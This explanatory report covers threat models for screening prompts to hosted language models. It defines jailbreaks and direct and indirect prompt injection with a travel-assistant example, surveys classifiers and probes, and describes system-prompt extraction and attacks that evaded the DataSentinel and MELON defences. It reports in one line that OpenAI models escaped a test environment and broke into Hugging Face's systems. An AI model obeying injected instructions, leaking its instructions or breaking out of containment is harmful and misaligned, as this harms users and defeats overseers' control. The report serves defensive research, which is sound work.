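# Threat models for screening prompts to a hosted language model: direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection

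## What an input screen is and what a threat model must state

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most people use a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers. They type a prompt and get an answer, but can't access the model's internals. Companies train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Because that training is imperfect, many companies add an input screen, which judges a prompt before or while the model answers it. The screen contains a classifier, a model that turns text into a score or a label.

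How well an input screen works depends on who is trying to get past it. A filter that stops a casual user with a prompt copied from a forum may do nothing against a motivated team with a month to work on it. Security engineers therefore write down which attacker they expect before they choose a defence, and they call this description a threat model.

### The path of one request

A travel company, for example, rents a model to run an assistant for its customers. It writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the server places before every conversation. Customers never see these instructions, which cover things like which refunds the assistant may promise. The company also connects a tool that reads a customer's email, so that the assistant can find booking confirmations.

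Four parties are involved. The provider runs the model. The operator, here the travel company, builds an application on it. The user is the customer who types messages to the application. A third party only writes content that the model reads, such as a hotel that sends a confirmation or a stranger who emails the customer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly distinguishes inference providers, which host and run models, from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when somebody uses ChatGPT.

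Suppose the customer asks when she can check in to her hotel. The server does not hand the model that question alone. Its simplest form of assembly appears in the work of Forough, Maheri and Haddadi (2025), in *GuardNet*, a proposed filter for jailbreaks (prompts built to get forbidden help that the model would otherwise refuse):

$$p = s \parallel u$$

Here $s$ is the hidden system prompt, $u$ is the user's text, and the bars mean that the server joins the two end to end. In a working assistant, the input also includes the earlier turns of the conversation and any content the assistant has fetched. The model first responds with a request to search the mailbox, and the server then runs the search, appends the emails it finds, and calls the model again. One question can therefore cause several model calls, and on the second call the input includes text that neither the company nor the customer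 wrote.

The screen's position on this path limits what it can catch. GuardNet sits in front of the model and receives only $u$. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence developed at Anthropic that uses two classifiers. The input classifier judges the whole input, while the output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the model produces it, and stops the answer if the score passes a set level. Only the input classifier is an input screen, but the two depend on each other. The researchers trained the input classifier, among other things, to block prompts that ask for an encoded answer, which the output classifier could not interpret. Later designs judge the prompt and answer together.

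The server usually compares the score with a threshold to decide what to do. If the score is below the threshold, the model answers. If it is above, the server can block the prompt, pass it to a weaker model that is less able to help with dangerous tasks, or let the answer through and log the exchange for someone to inspect. Blocking a prompt by mistake denies a customer her answer, while logging it affects only her privacy but doesn't stop a harmful answer. A designer can use several thresholds, such as a low one for logging and a high one for blocking.

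### Three prompts for the travel assistant

A customer asks the assistant how to alter a passport so that it passes border control. This is a direct harmful request because the provider's policy forbids the help and the customer does not disguise what he wants.

Another customer wants the same information but puts the question inside a long piece of fiction, where the passport looks like a plot detail. If the model then gives the help it would have refused the first man, the prompt is a jailbreak.

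The last case is the woman with the hotel booking, who does nothing wrong. A stranger has sent her an email that resembles a confirmation and contains, among the ordinary details, instructions for the assistant to send her travel documents to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, text that makes an application follow instructions its author had no authority to give, and an indirect one, since it arrives in content the model reads. (Researchers do not all draw the borders between these categories in the same place.)

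A filter that receives only the user's text has something to detect in the two passport cases, but in the hotel case it receives only a harmless question about check-in times. Forough and colleagues designed GuardNet for jailbreaks, so this is not a flaw in their design, but an operator who used such a filter as the travel assistant's only screen would have no protection against the email. Screening the email for forbidden topics might not help much either. A customer could properly ask the assistant to send a travel document to an address, and the request in the email is a problem because she didn't make it.

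### Three kinds of classifier

The most familiar kind is a text classifier that is small relative to the model it protects. Engineers fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned language models as classifiers. They generated the examples with another language model, working from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and what to restrict. A constitution for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals.

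A provider can also screen prompts without training a classifier, by giving a general-purpose language model the written policy and the prompt and asking for a verdict. Changing the policy then takes only a few minutes of editing, but every check requires a full call to a general model. Sharma and colleagues tried prompted classifiers first but preferred fine-tuning, because it let them fix weaknesses systematically and because a specialised model can do the work with much less computation.

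A linear probe does without a separate reading of the text. As a model processes a prompt it computes long arrays of numbers, its activations, and the probe calculates a score from those. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the form:

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_{\ell} + b)$$

A linear probe takes the model's activations $h_{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, multiplies them by weights $W$ and adds an offset $b$. The function $g$ then converts the result into a prediction, such as a probability that the prompt is harmful. Engineers fit $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples. Because the provider has already computed the activations, running the probe takes almost no extra computation. High accuracy shows that the property is present in the activations in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the information may be absent or the probe may be too simple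 to find it.

Probes take less compute to run than separate classifiers and, on the evidence of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), give up little protection. The paper compares a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using activations from all the model's layers, with two separate fine-tuned classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from an internal model about a third of that size. With every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the probe was nearly as resistant to attack as the separate classifiers. The saving applies only to running the probe, because its training labels came from a classifier fine-tuned from a Claude Sonnet model, which had to be built first.

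Designers often chain the kinds together. A probe scores every prompt and passes only those it flags as suspicious to a language model, which uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to object detection in images, where Viola and Jones showed in 2001 that a first layer needing little computation could discard most of the negatives. It also cites a 2025 result by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in which such a chain kept most of the language model's performance while using not much more compute than the probe alone.

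Only a party that runs the model can read its activations, so a travel company that rents a closed model cannot use a probe. It can still put a text classifier or a prompted model in front of its application. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that classifiers and monitoring end users may be relevant to such downstream developers as well as to the companies that make the models.

### How to count errors

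The detection rate is the share of attacks that the screen flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Neither rate is informative without the other, because a screen that flags every prompt has a perfect detection rate. This is why *Constitutional Classifiers++* sets the refusal rate first and then compares resistance to attack.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system, including both the screen and the model. Suppose that testers send 1,000 attacks, the screen blocks 900, and the model refuses 70 of the 100 that get past. The detection rate is 90% and the attack success rate is 3%. The model's refusal rate has to be measured on the attacks that get past the screen, because attacks that fool the screen may also be better than average at fooling the model.

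Published figures rarely match these definitions exactly. Sharma and colleagues report that their improved classifiers raised refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is close to a false positive rate, although some of the extra refusals may have been correct. They also report that the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held back from training, counting both the model's own refusals and the screen's, compared with 14% without classifiers. Forough and colleagues call the detection rate recall and pair it with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test set, but the false positive rate does not, so it is easier to apply laboratory measurements of it to a live service, provided that the harmless prompts are similar.

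### What a threat model must state

A usable threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and budget, and what counts as a failure of the screen. GuardNet's is a fairly typical example. The attacker has black-box access, meaning that he can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the internals. He may send unlimited queries in any form that fits the model's maximum input, and may use automated attack tools. He cannot alter the system prompt, the model or the filter. His goal is to extract part of the hidden system prompt or to obtain content that the policy forbids.

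Most of that is clear and useful, but the measure of success doesn't suit an attacker with unlimited queries. Forough and colleagues judge the filter by its F₁ score, an average of precision and recall over a collection of prompts, while such an attacker may need only one prompt that works. If a screen misses one attack in 500 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure, so if anything this figure is too low. The threat model has to state how many attempts the attacker can make, and the test has to use all of them.

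Sharma and colleagues based their definition of failure on the threat that a person without training could make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with a model's help. Such a person needs detailed, reliable answers to most of the many questions that arise, because he cannot check the answers himself. The researchers therefore aimed to prevent a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. They invited 405 people to find one, offered up to $15,000, and set ten forbidden questions. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody obtained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. The best attempt answered six questions in detail similar to the unrestricted model's.

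Participants did extract some harmful information. If the researchers had counted any forbidden answer as a failure, the same 3,000 hours would have shown that the screen failed. Their actual definition seems right for a weapon that takes dozens of correct steps, but it would be a poor one for the travel assistant's mailbox, where a single successful email does the damage. Failures can also occur outside the classifier. The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an implementation error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the participant after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

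For the travel assistant, the operator would need at least two entries. The details below are assumptions for the example.

| | Customer who wants forbidden help | Stranger who sends an email |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Instructions for altering a passport that would work | The customer's travel documents, sent to an outside address |
| Knowledge | The assistant's answers, but not its system prompt | A guess that some assistant reads the mailbox |
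| Abilities | Types anything, over many turns | Writes emails, and cannot type in the customer's conversation |
| Budget | An ordinary account and a few evenings | Many cheap emails, and perhaps an account of his own to rehearse on |
| Failure of the screen | He receives usable instructions | The assistant sends the documents, even once |

### Where blocking and monitoring sit at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is a current example of how these parts are arranged. Much of it is about containing models rather than screening users. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The attacker in the travel example enters only at the last of the three stages OpenAI describes, which are research, use by its own staff, and public release.

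OpenAI layers four safeguards, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises as alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend); limits on the files, tools and networks the model can access; blocking safeguards; and monitoring with a response. The blocking safeguards judge both users' requests and the model's actions. Checking actions matters in a case like the hotel email because it could still stop the transfer of documents even if no classifier has spotted the stranger's instructions.

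OpenAI's *path to astra*, a September 2026 account of the preparations for an earlier release, gives a shorter list for cyber abuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection. It adds that the company introduced activation classifiers, the family that includes linear probes, with GPT-5.6.

Monitoring covers more than blocking does. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it now extends to most internal and external uses of OpenAI's models. 日本時事新聞 reports that after a public release, AI agents and human reviewers also search past activity for users involved in cyberattacks, in work on biological weapons, or in copying a model's abilities without permission. These investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which a classifier judging one prompt cannot do. But they act after the fact. Closing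 an account may prevent the next fifty questions about passports, but it does not recall an answer the customer has already read or documents that have left the mailbox. Unless the travel company passes on some identifier for each customer, all of their prompts may reach the provider under the company's single account, making it hard to tell the customers apart.

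## How direct requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections are told apart

An investigator who finds that the travel assistant has sent a customer's documents to an outside address needs to know whom to act against. A jailbreak comes from the customer, whereas an indirect prompt injection comes from somebody else and the customer is its victim. In practice, the name given to an attack is a poor guide to who is responsible, because security researchers have defined "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" in several incompatible ways since 2022.

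### Where the terms came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed a weakness in programs built on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI rented to developers. The program in his example sent GPT-3 an instruction to translate some English text into French, followed by the text. When the text was itself an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt, GPT-3 printed the taunt. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had already reported the problem to OpenAI in May as "command injection".

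Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, a visitor can delete a table by typing a fragment of a command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped that language models could offer the same separation, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison can lead engineers to choose the wrong defences, because current models enforce no security boundary inside a prompt.

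Later in 2022 Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro divided these attacks by what they achieve. In goal hijacking, the attacker replaces the application's task with a different one. In prompt leaking, the attacker gets the application to print its hidden instructions. That September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work, and strangers attacked it in both ways. They got it to post its instructions, and to post that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

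These injections are direct because the attackers typed their instructions into the application themselves. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, the kind in the hotel email. The distinction matters mainly because a direct injection usually harms the operator, who loses control of a bot or the secrecy of a prompt, while an indirect one can harm a user who has done nothing unusual. In October 2023, for instance, Johann Rehberger showed that text in an uploaded image could make GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, send the contents of a private conversation to a server he controlled.

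### Rival definitions

People soon began to use the new term "prompt injection" for jailbreaks as well. Willison objected in March 2024 with a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, now part of his series *Prompt injection* (2025). He wrote that jailbreaks "attempt to subvert safety filters built into the LLMs themselves". Prompt injection is an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted text. Somebody can therefore jailbreak a bare model that has no system prompt, but this isn't prompt injection because there are no trusted instructions to join to their text.

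He wanted to keep the terms separate because he thought a jailbreak usually led to an embarrassing screenshot, while an injection could expose a person's password-reset emails. His view of jailbreaks has proved less accurate than his view of injections. Within a year, Sharma and colleagues were treating jailbreaks as a possible route to chemical weapons.

Under Willison's test, the classification of a prompt can depend on where the developer put the restriction it overcomes, which the user cannot see. Developers train some restrictions into a model and write others into its system prompt, as OpenAI did with many of ChatGPT's limits on generating images. A user who talks the model out of a trained restriction has jailbroken it. If the restriction was only in the system prompt, the same words would also be a prompt injection. Willison accepts that the categories overlap and that an injection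 can sometimes produce a jailbreak.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Its 2025 entry on prompt injection, as Real Python reports it, describes jailbreaking as the form in which the attacker's input makes the model "disregard its safety protocols entirely". Under this definition, the word "injection" no longer indicates who wrote the text. OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 list in August. Prompt injection still ranks first, and SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* describes it just as broadly, as user input that alters a model's intended behaviour.

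The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks by how they reach the model. Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker queries the model, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the model will read it. Jailbreaks and attempts to extract a system prompt are both direct prompting attacks. Other documents that cite "NIST's definition" may be using an earlier edition, summarised in SoS-VO's *How AI Can Be Hacked With Prompt Injection*, which called both types of attack prompt injection.

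Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead distinguish the two by whose intent the attack violates. In a jailbreak, the user tries to "go against the intent of the model designer". In a prompt injection, a bad actor makes the system depart from what the user intended. This is probably the most useful published definition for someone designing a screen, because it identifies the victim. However, it doesn't clearly cover violations of the operator's intent. A customer who gets the travel assistant to write his homework violates the operator's intent, but not the model designer's or his own.

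Datta and Rajasekar's *JavelinGuard* (2025), which presents a family of small classifiers for detecting attacks, distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by their wording. In its definitions, a jailbreak works by "explicitly overriding the model's policy constraints", for example by telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, while an injection embeds deceptive commands in otherwise harmless text. But Goodside's 2022 prompt, for which Willison coined the term "prompt injection", also told the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

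Usage elsewhere is no more settled. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, includes changing a model's weights, which an attacker with black-box access cannot do. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, used "prompt injections" in October 2025 only for instructions hidden in websites, emails and other sources, which excludes direct injections. Sander Schulhoff, one of Nasr's co-authors, recounts in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* how a discussion with Goodside, Willison and Greshake led him to revise his definitions.

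### One prompt, several labels

Suppose a customer tells the travel assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and print them. Willison would call this prompt injection, because the customer's text competes with the operator's and no safety filter in the model is involved. OWASP's 2025 entry also classifies it as prompt injection, but NIST's report classifies it as information extraction, a branch of direct prompting separate from jailbreaking. Under Nasr and colleagues' definition, it cannot be an injection, because the customer is the attacker, not the victim, and it is a jailbreak only if the travel company counts as a model designer. It is a jailbreak under Datta and Rajasekar's criterion because of its wording, although their paper also lists revealing a system prompt among the results of prompt injection.

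Disagreements like this reach classifiers through the training data. Datta and Rajasekar trained theirs on 120,021 prompts, of which 75,250 were harmless. They drew on at least eight public collections and added examples they wrote or generated themselves. When one collection labels the customer's prompt as injection and another labels a near-copy as jailbreak, the classifier is penalised during training whichever label it gives. Which label it learns for such prompts then depends largely on which collection is bigger.

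Merging the two labels removes that contradiction. Datta and Rajasekar did this in their tests, counting both kinds of attack as "malicious", because most public benchmarks do not distinguish them. But their best classifier has a separate output for each kind, and a test with merged labels cannot measure how often it confuses the two.

Merging the collections also doesn't help when they disagree about what is harmless. WildGuardTest, a public test set, labels one prompt a jailbreak that includes instructions to play a linguist discussing the translation of a historical novel and to override all previous requests. Datta and Rajasekar consider this label a mistake. They also complain that other classifiers treat plainly toxic text as jailbreaking, which puts direct harmful requests in the same category as jailbreaks.

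A company that buys a prompt screen can be misled by its label. Willison warned in 2024 that a product sold as a "prompt injection" detector but trained on jailbreaks might let through an email telling an assistant to forward sales figures. Datta and Rajasekar's measurements support his warning. Prompt-Guard-2-86M, a small classifier from Meta, missed about 18% of the jailbreaks in the ToxicChat collection, but 66 of the 67 attacks in their sample from BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections.

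### Three questions for sorting a prompt

A team can avoid much of this confusion by recording three things about each example instead of a single contested label: who wrote the text, whose rule it breaks, and whether the provider would forbid the aim if somebody stated it plainly.

The first question is who wrote the text, because the author may not be the sender. A customer might paste the hotel's email into the chat, or upload an image containing text she cannot see, like the one Goodside made in 2023 with off-white writing on a white background. In both cases, a third party wrote the instructions, even though they arrived in her message. Conversely, a customer might email himself a jailbreak, hoping that the screen checks only what he types. The screen can observe how text arrived, but it has to infer who wrote it.

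The rule may belong to the provider, whose policy covers every application built on the model; the operator, who decides what this application is for; or the user, who decides what happens to her own data. A provider's rule is still the provider's whether it is enforced through training or through a sentence in a system prompt, so whose rule it is does not depend on details that the attacker cannot see.

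The three types can be told apart by whether the provider would allow the same request if the customer made it in plain words. If the provider would forbid it, the prompt is a direct harmful request when its author asked plainly and a jailbreak when the author disguised the aim. If the provider would allow it, the prompt is an injection when its author lacked the authority to give the instruction, and is otherwise acceptable under this test.

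The test gives the two passport requests and the hotel email the same labels as before. The email counts as an injection and not a jailbreak because the provider would let the customer send those documents herself. If the travel company wants its instructions kept secret, the customer who asks for the system prompt breaks one of the operator's rules, and his prompt is a direct injection.

A prompt can be both an injection and a jailbreak. Suppose the stranger's email contains a story designed to make the assistant write fraudulent payment requests to the customer's friends. It is an indirect injection because a third party wrote it. It is also a jailbreak because the story disguises a fraud that the provider would forbid even if the customer asked for it. The operator needs the injection label to avoid closing the customer's account for something she did not write, and the jailbreak label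 to recognize that a jailbreak classifier should run on incoming mail as well as on what customers type.

A user might tell the travel company's assistant to ignore its instructions and write a birthday poem. He wrote the text himself, and the provider allows poems. If the company has restricted the assistant to travel, this is a direct injection, about as dangerous as Willison's example of tricking a translation program into talking like a pirate. If the company has no such restriction, the prompt breaks nobody's rule and is not an attack, even though it resembles one. A classifier that reacts to the wording would flag the prompt in either case.

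A prompt injection can happen without an attacker. In June 2024, a developer was testing a chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation for one of Willison's programs. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. Its search had retrieved release notes in which Willison demonstrated the program by telling a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. The chatbot followed his instruction even though he had no authority over it and had not sought any.

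Some attacks on AI applications fall outside all three categories. Willison (2026) describes an attack that led a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for its user, to start malware. He later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website involved. The agent's surroundings misled it instead, so a screen that searches for planted instructions would have found none.

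### The three kinds compared

Direct requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections differ most in how easily a screen can identify them from the text alone. A plain request for forbidden help is usually recognizable from its wording. An injection may look like routine office business. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, the planted text resembles an access-policy notice and presents the harmful step as a prerequisite for the user's own task. The same notice could be legitimate if it came from the user's employer.

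The account that submits a direct request or a jailbreak normally belongs to the attacker, so a provider can act against the attacker by closing it. An indirect injection is submitted through the victim's account, and the attacker may have no account to close.

| | Direct harmful request | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | The user, often with a method copied from someone else | Indirect: a third party. Direct: the user |
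| Victim | Usually people outside the conversation | Usually people outside the conversation | Indirect: usually the user. Direct: usually the operator |
| Rule broken | The provider's policy | The provider's policy | Indirect: the user's control of her data and tools. Direct: the operator's instructions |
| Does the harm show in the text alone? | Usually | Sometimes; the author disguises the aim and may spread it over several messages | Often not, because the same instruction could be proper from someone else |
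| What the screen must see | The user's message, with enough of the conversation to understand it | The whole conversation, and preferably the answer | Indirect: the user's request, the outside content and its source, and the action the model proposes. Direct: the operator's instructions and the user's message |
| Does banning the sender help? | Somewhat, until he opens another account | Somewhat, but other people may have the method | Indirect: closing the account punishes the victim, and blocking the outside sender works only until he changes address. Direct: somewhat, until he opens another account |

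## What the attacker knows when the system prompt is hidden

A customer who tells the travel assistant to ignore its instructions has never seen them. Published threat models usually describe this with a phrase such as "no access to the system prompt", which means that the attacker can neither write the prompt nor read it. The restriction on writing is much more reliable than the restriction on reading.

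### Reading the prompt and writing it

The server prevents customers from changing the system prompt. It places the travel company's text before the conversation, and nothing a customer types can alter that text. A customer can still type something that looks like a system prompt, and the model may follow it because models don't enforce boundaries within a prompt.

Nothing comparable enforces the restriction on reading. A model needs the system prompt in its input to follow it, so unless the operator adds a check on the answers, only the model's training stops it from repeating the prompt to a customer who asks.

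The user of a finished application can normally neither read nor write the system prompt. A developer who rents the model through the provider's programming interface writes the system prompt and so can also read it. However, Song, Xie and Yin (2026) note in *AISA* that many such services add a fixed safety instruction that their customers cannot change. A third party, such as the stranger who emails the customer, knows the least because he does not see the assistant's replies.

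Attackers can change position, however. If the assistant refuses to help a man alter his passport, he can open a developer account for the same model and write his own system prompt. The travel company's instructions then no longer apply, and he only has to get past the provider's defences. The stranger can sign up as a customer, or pay for access to the model and build an imitation of the assistant to practise on, although the provider would then have a record of his attempts.

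### The attackers in five published threat models

Researchers who propose a defence have to decide how much of this to assume the attacker knows. The five examples here are from 2025 and 2026. GuardNet (Forough and colleagues) is the filter that receives only the user's text. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) detects prompt injections by comparing the task an application is supposed to do with the tasks its input asks for. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for jailbreaks by reducing each prompt to a structured summary, rebuilding the prompt from it, and checking what was lost. AISA scores a prompt from the model's activations and steers the model towards a refusal when the score is high. The fifth, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), is a public test built for an industry consortium.

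| | System prompt | The defence | Queries | Surrogate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNet (Forough and colleagues) | Cannot alter it; extracting it is one of his goals | Cannot see its internal features or alter its code | Unlimited | No explicit statement, but he may use automated attack tools |
| PromptSleuth (Wang and colleagues) | No access | Starts with the refusal messages and learns by probing | Unlimited | No statement |
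| DoubtProbe (Yin and colleagues) | No statement | Cannot see its internals; sees only the final outcome | No stated limit | No statement |
| AISA (Song and colleagues) | Cannot alter it; no statement on reading | Does not know which defence is in place, if any | No stated limit | Yes, with full access to their internals and ample computing power |
| MLCommons (Maple and colleagues) | No access | No access to the safety classifier's implementation | One prompt, with no follow-up | No statement |

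These attackers have little in common except that none can see inside the target. The MLCommons attacker sends one prompt and doesn't try again, like someone testing a jailbreak copied from a forum. Song and colleagues consider that the most common case in practice. The PromptSleuth attacker, by contrast, keeps trying and learns from every refusal.

Only AISA explicitly includes surrogate models, which an attacker runs privately to prepare attacks. GuardNet allows them indirectly, because the tools its attacker may use include PLeak, which optimises its queries on a surrogate, according to *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

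Yin and colleagues also write the attacker's objective as a formula:

$$\sup_{Q} \Pr\left[\mathrm{DEF}(Q)=\text{Pass} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{JUDGE}(R)=\text{True}\right]$$

Here $Q$ is the attacker's prompt, $R$ is the model's response, and the probability is that the defence passes the prompt and a judge finds the response harmful. $\sup$ is the highest value of this probability that any prompt can approach. The formula assumes an attacker who has already found the best possible prompt, so it doesn't account for limited knowledge or a limited budget. This attacker is far stronger than a fixed collection of known jailbreaks can represent.

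None of the five threat models gives the attacker a copy of the system prompt. GuardNet's comes closest, since it includes the possibility that the attacker extracts the prompt. But it does not cover what the attacker could do next, and an attacker with unlimited queries can use the extracted prompt to write later ones.

### How long the prompt stays secret

An attacker can often recover a hidden system prompt. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested extraction attacks on seven open models with three collections of prompts. Depending on the model, the attacks recovered on average between 42.5% and 74.1% of prompts exactly, and between 67.9% and 94.5% approximately. An approximate copy is usually enough for an attacker who wants to know the rules, and the attacks sometimes recovered far more prompts approximately than exactly. On one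 collection, they recovered 14.4% of a Llama 2 model's prompts exactly and 76.5% approximately.

Those models are old, but newer ones leak too. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports an attack on 363 models from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Each model had a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, tried to get the models to print the code. It succeeded with 296 and failed with 50. The remaining 17 could not be tested, for example because they produced only audio, so the success rate among testable models was about 86%. In one unsupervised stretch of about five and a half hours, the agent added 59 models to the list.

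Each success shows that a model followed a user's request over its system prompt at least once. It does not show that the model would leak a customer's card number as readily, since that might trigger other safeguards. The 50 failures do not prove that those models are secure, although they withstood techniques that had worked on the others. Three models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, all still available when the researchers finalized their list in October 2026, were among those that revealed the code.

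The test counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact code. So a short program on the operator's server that searched each answer for the code would have blocked every successful attack the researchers recorded. Attackers would presumably respond by asking for the code in pieces or in an altered form. Serpa and colleagues still recommend such checks outside the model, along with keeping secrets out of the system prompt.

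Zheng and colleagues report a still higher figure, 100% of 41 commercial models, but they usually had no true prompt to compare with, and they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts, made in different ways, produced similar text. They classified only 2% of the results as verbatim, and 68% as a basic identity with some generic guidelines, which a model could probably produce without any hidden prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. The researchers attribute this to training data that contained other models' output, which suggests that some of the "extracted" text also came from training.

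Their method recovers real prompts in cases where they could check. xAI has published the system prompt of its model Grok, and the extracted text scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers obtained 6,973 tokens of instructions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, simply by asking. They also tested two defences on four leading models, using prompts they had written themselves. An order to keep the prompt secret lowered the average similarity score from 0.719 to 0.676, and a much longer warning that described the known extraction techniques lowered it to 0.587.

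Some providers publish their system prompts, though perhaps not all the prompts they use. On the day it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic posted a system prompt of 31,881 characters. Within hours, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted a file of 953,659 characters, which he said he had taken from Claude Code, according to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026). The file is about thirty times as long as the published prompt, but that ratio exaggerates what was missing, because about 330,000 characters define 128 tools and only about 196,000 contain rules on behaviour, memory and safety. The article also mentions a file of some 120,000 characters that circulated as the internal prompt of Claude Fable 5 when that model came out in June.

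Outsiders should treat both files as unverified claims. A leaked prompt may mix genuine instructions with text the model invented, and its length is not evidence of whether it is genuine. But an attacker does not need an authenticated document, because he can try what the file suggests and keep whatever works.

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises operators not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and similar data out of it. The Japanese version of the entry, *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, argues that the real risk comes from what operators use the prompt for, such as storing credentials or deciding who may see which data, rather than from disclosure of its wording. An attacker who never sees the wording can still work out many of the restrictions by using the application.

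So a customer of the travel company may well learn that the assistant can promise refunds up to a certain amount. The leak is a minor embarrassment if the payment system enforces that limit, but if only the prompt enforces it, the company had a problem even before the leak.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and two defences that keep a secret

OWASP's advice is an instance of a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883. He argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so only the key has to stay secret. A design known to thousands of soldiers will get out, and replacing it takes years, whereas an army can change a key overnight.

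Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer of an input screen should assume that the attacker knows which classifier is in use and how it works. Nasr and colleagues make this assumption. AISA assumes a weaker attacker than the principle allows, one who does not know what defence he faces. This assumption is awkward because anyone can read the details of AISA's method.

The principle allows a defence to rely on a secret, as long as the secret is hard to guess and easy to replace. Two recent defences against prompt injection depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know, and Nasr and colleagues included both in their wider study of attacks tailored to specific defences.

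DataSentinel, by Liu and colleagues, tests outside content before the application uses it. A separate language model receives the content together with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore everything else. The content counts as safe if the model repeats the key. Otherwise, something in the content has presumably diverted the model, and the system raises an alarm. The developers trained this detector against simulated attackers and reported that it missed almost no attacks.

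Nasr and colleagues gave the application one of two tasks, judging the sentiment of a text or detecting spam, and tried to make it perform the other. They evaded DataSentinel in every case. The application did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

The attack did not require discovering the key. DataSentinel relies on the assumption that any text able to redirect the application will also stop the detector from repeating the key, and that assumption turned out to be false. A fresh key for every message would not have helped. The defence formally satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, since its secret is random and replaceable, but its security did not depend on that secret.

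MELON, by Zhu and colleagues, runs the model twice. In the first run, the assistant reads the customer's mail to answer her question, and the system records every tool the assistant tries to use. In the second run, a harmless request to summarise the retrieved content replaces her question. Summarising emails gives the assistant no reason to send passport scans anywhere, so if it tries to send them in both runs, the instruction must have come from the emails, and MELON flags them.

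The attacker is not supposed to know MELON's replacement request. Nasr and colleagues ran an automated attack without giving it any information about MELON, and it succeeded in 76% of cases with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The search happened to find texts that triggered the harmful action in the ordinary run but not in the summarising run. When they included full details of MELON's design in the attack, the success rate rose to 95%.

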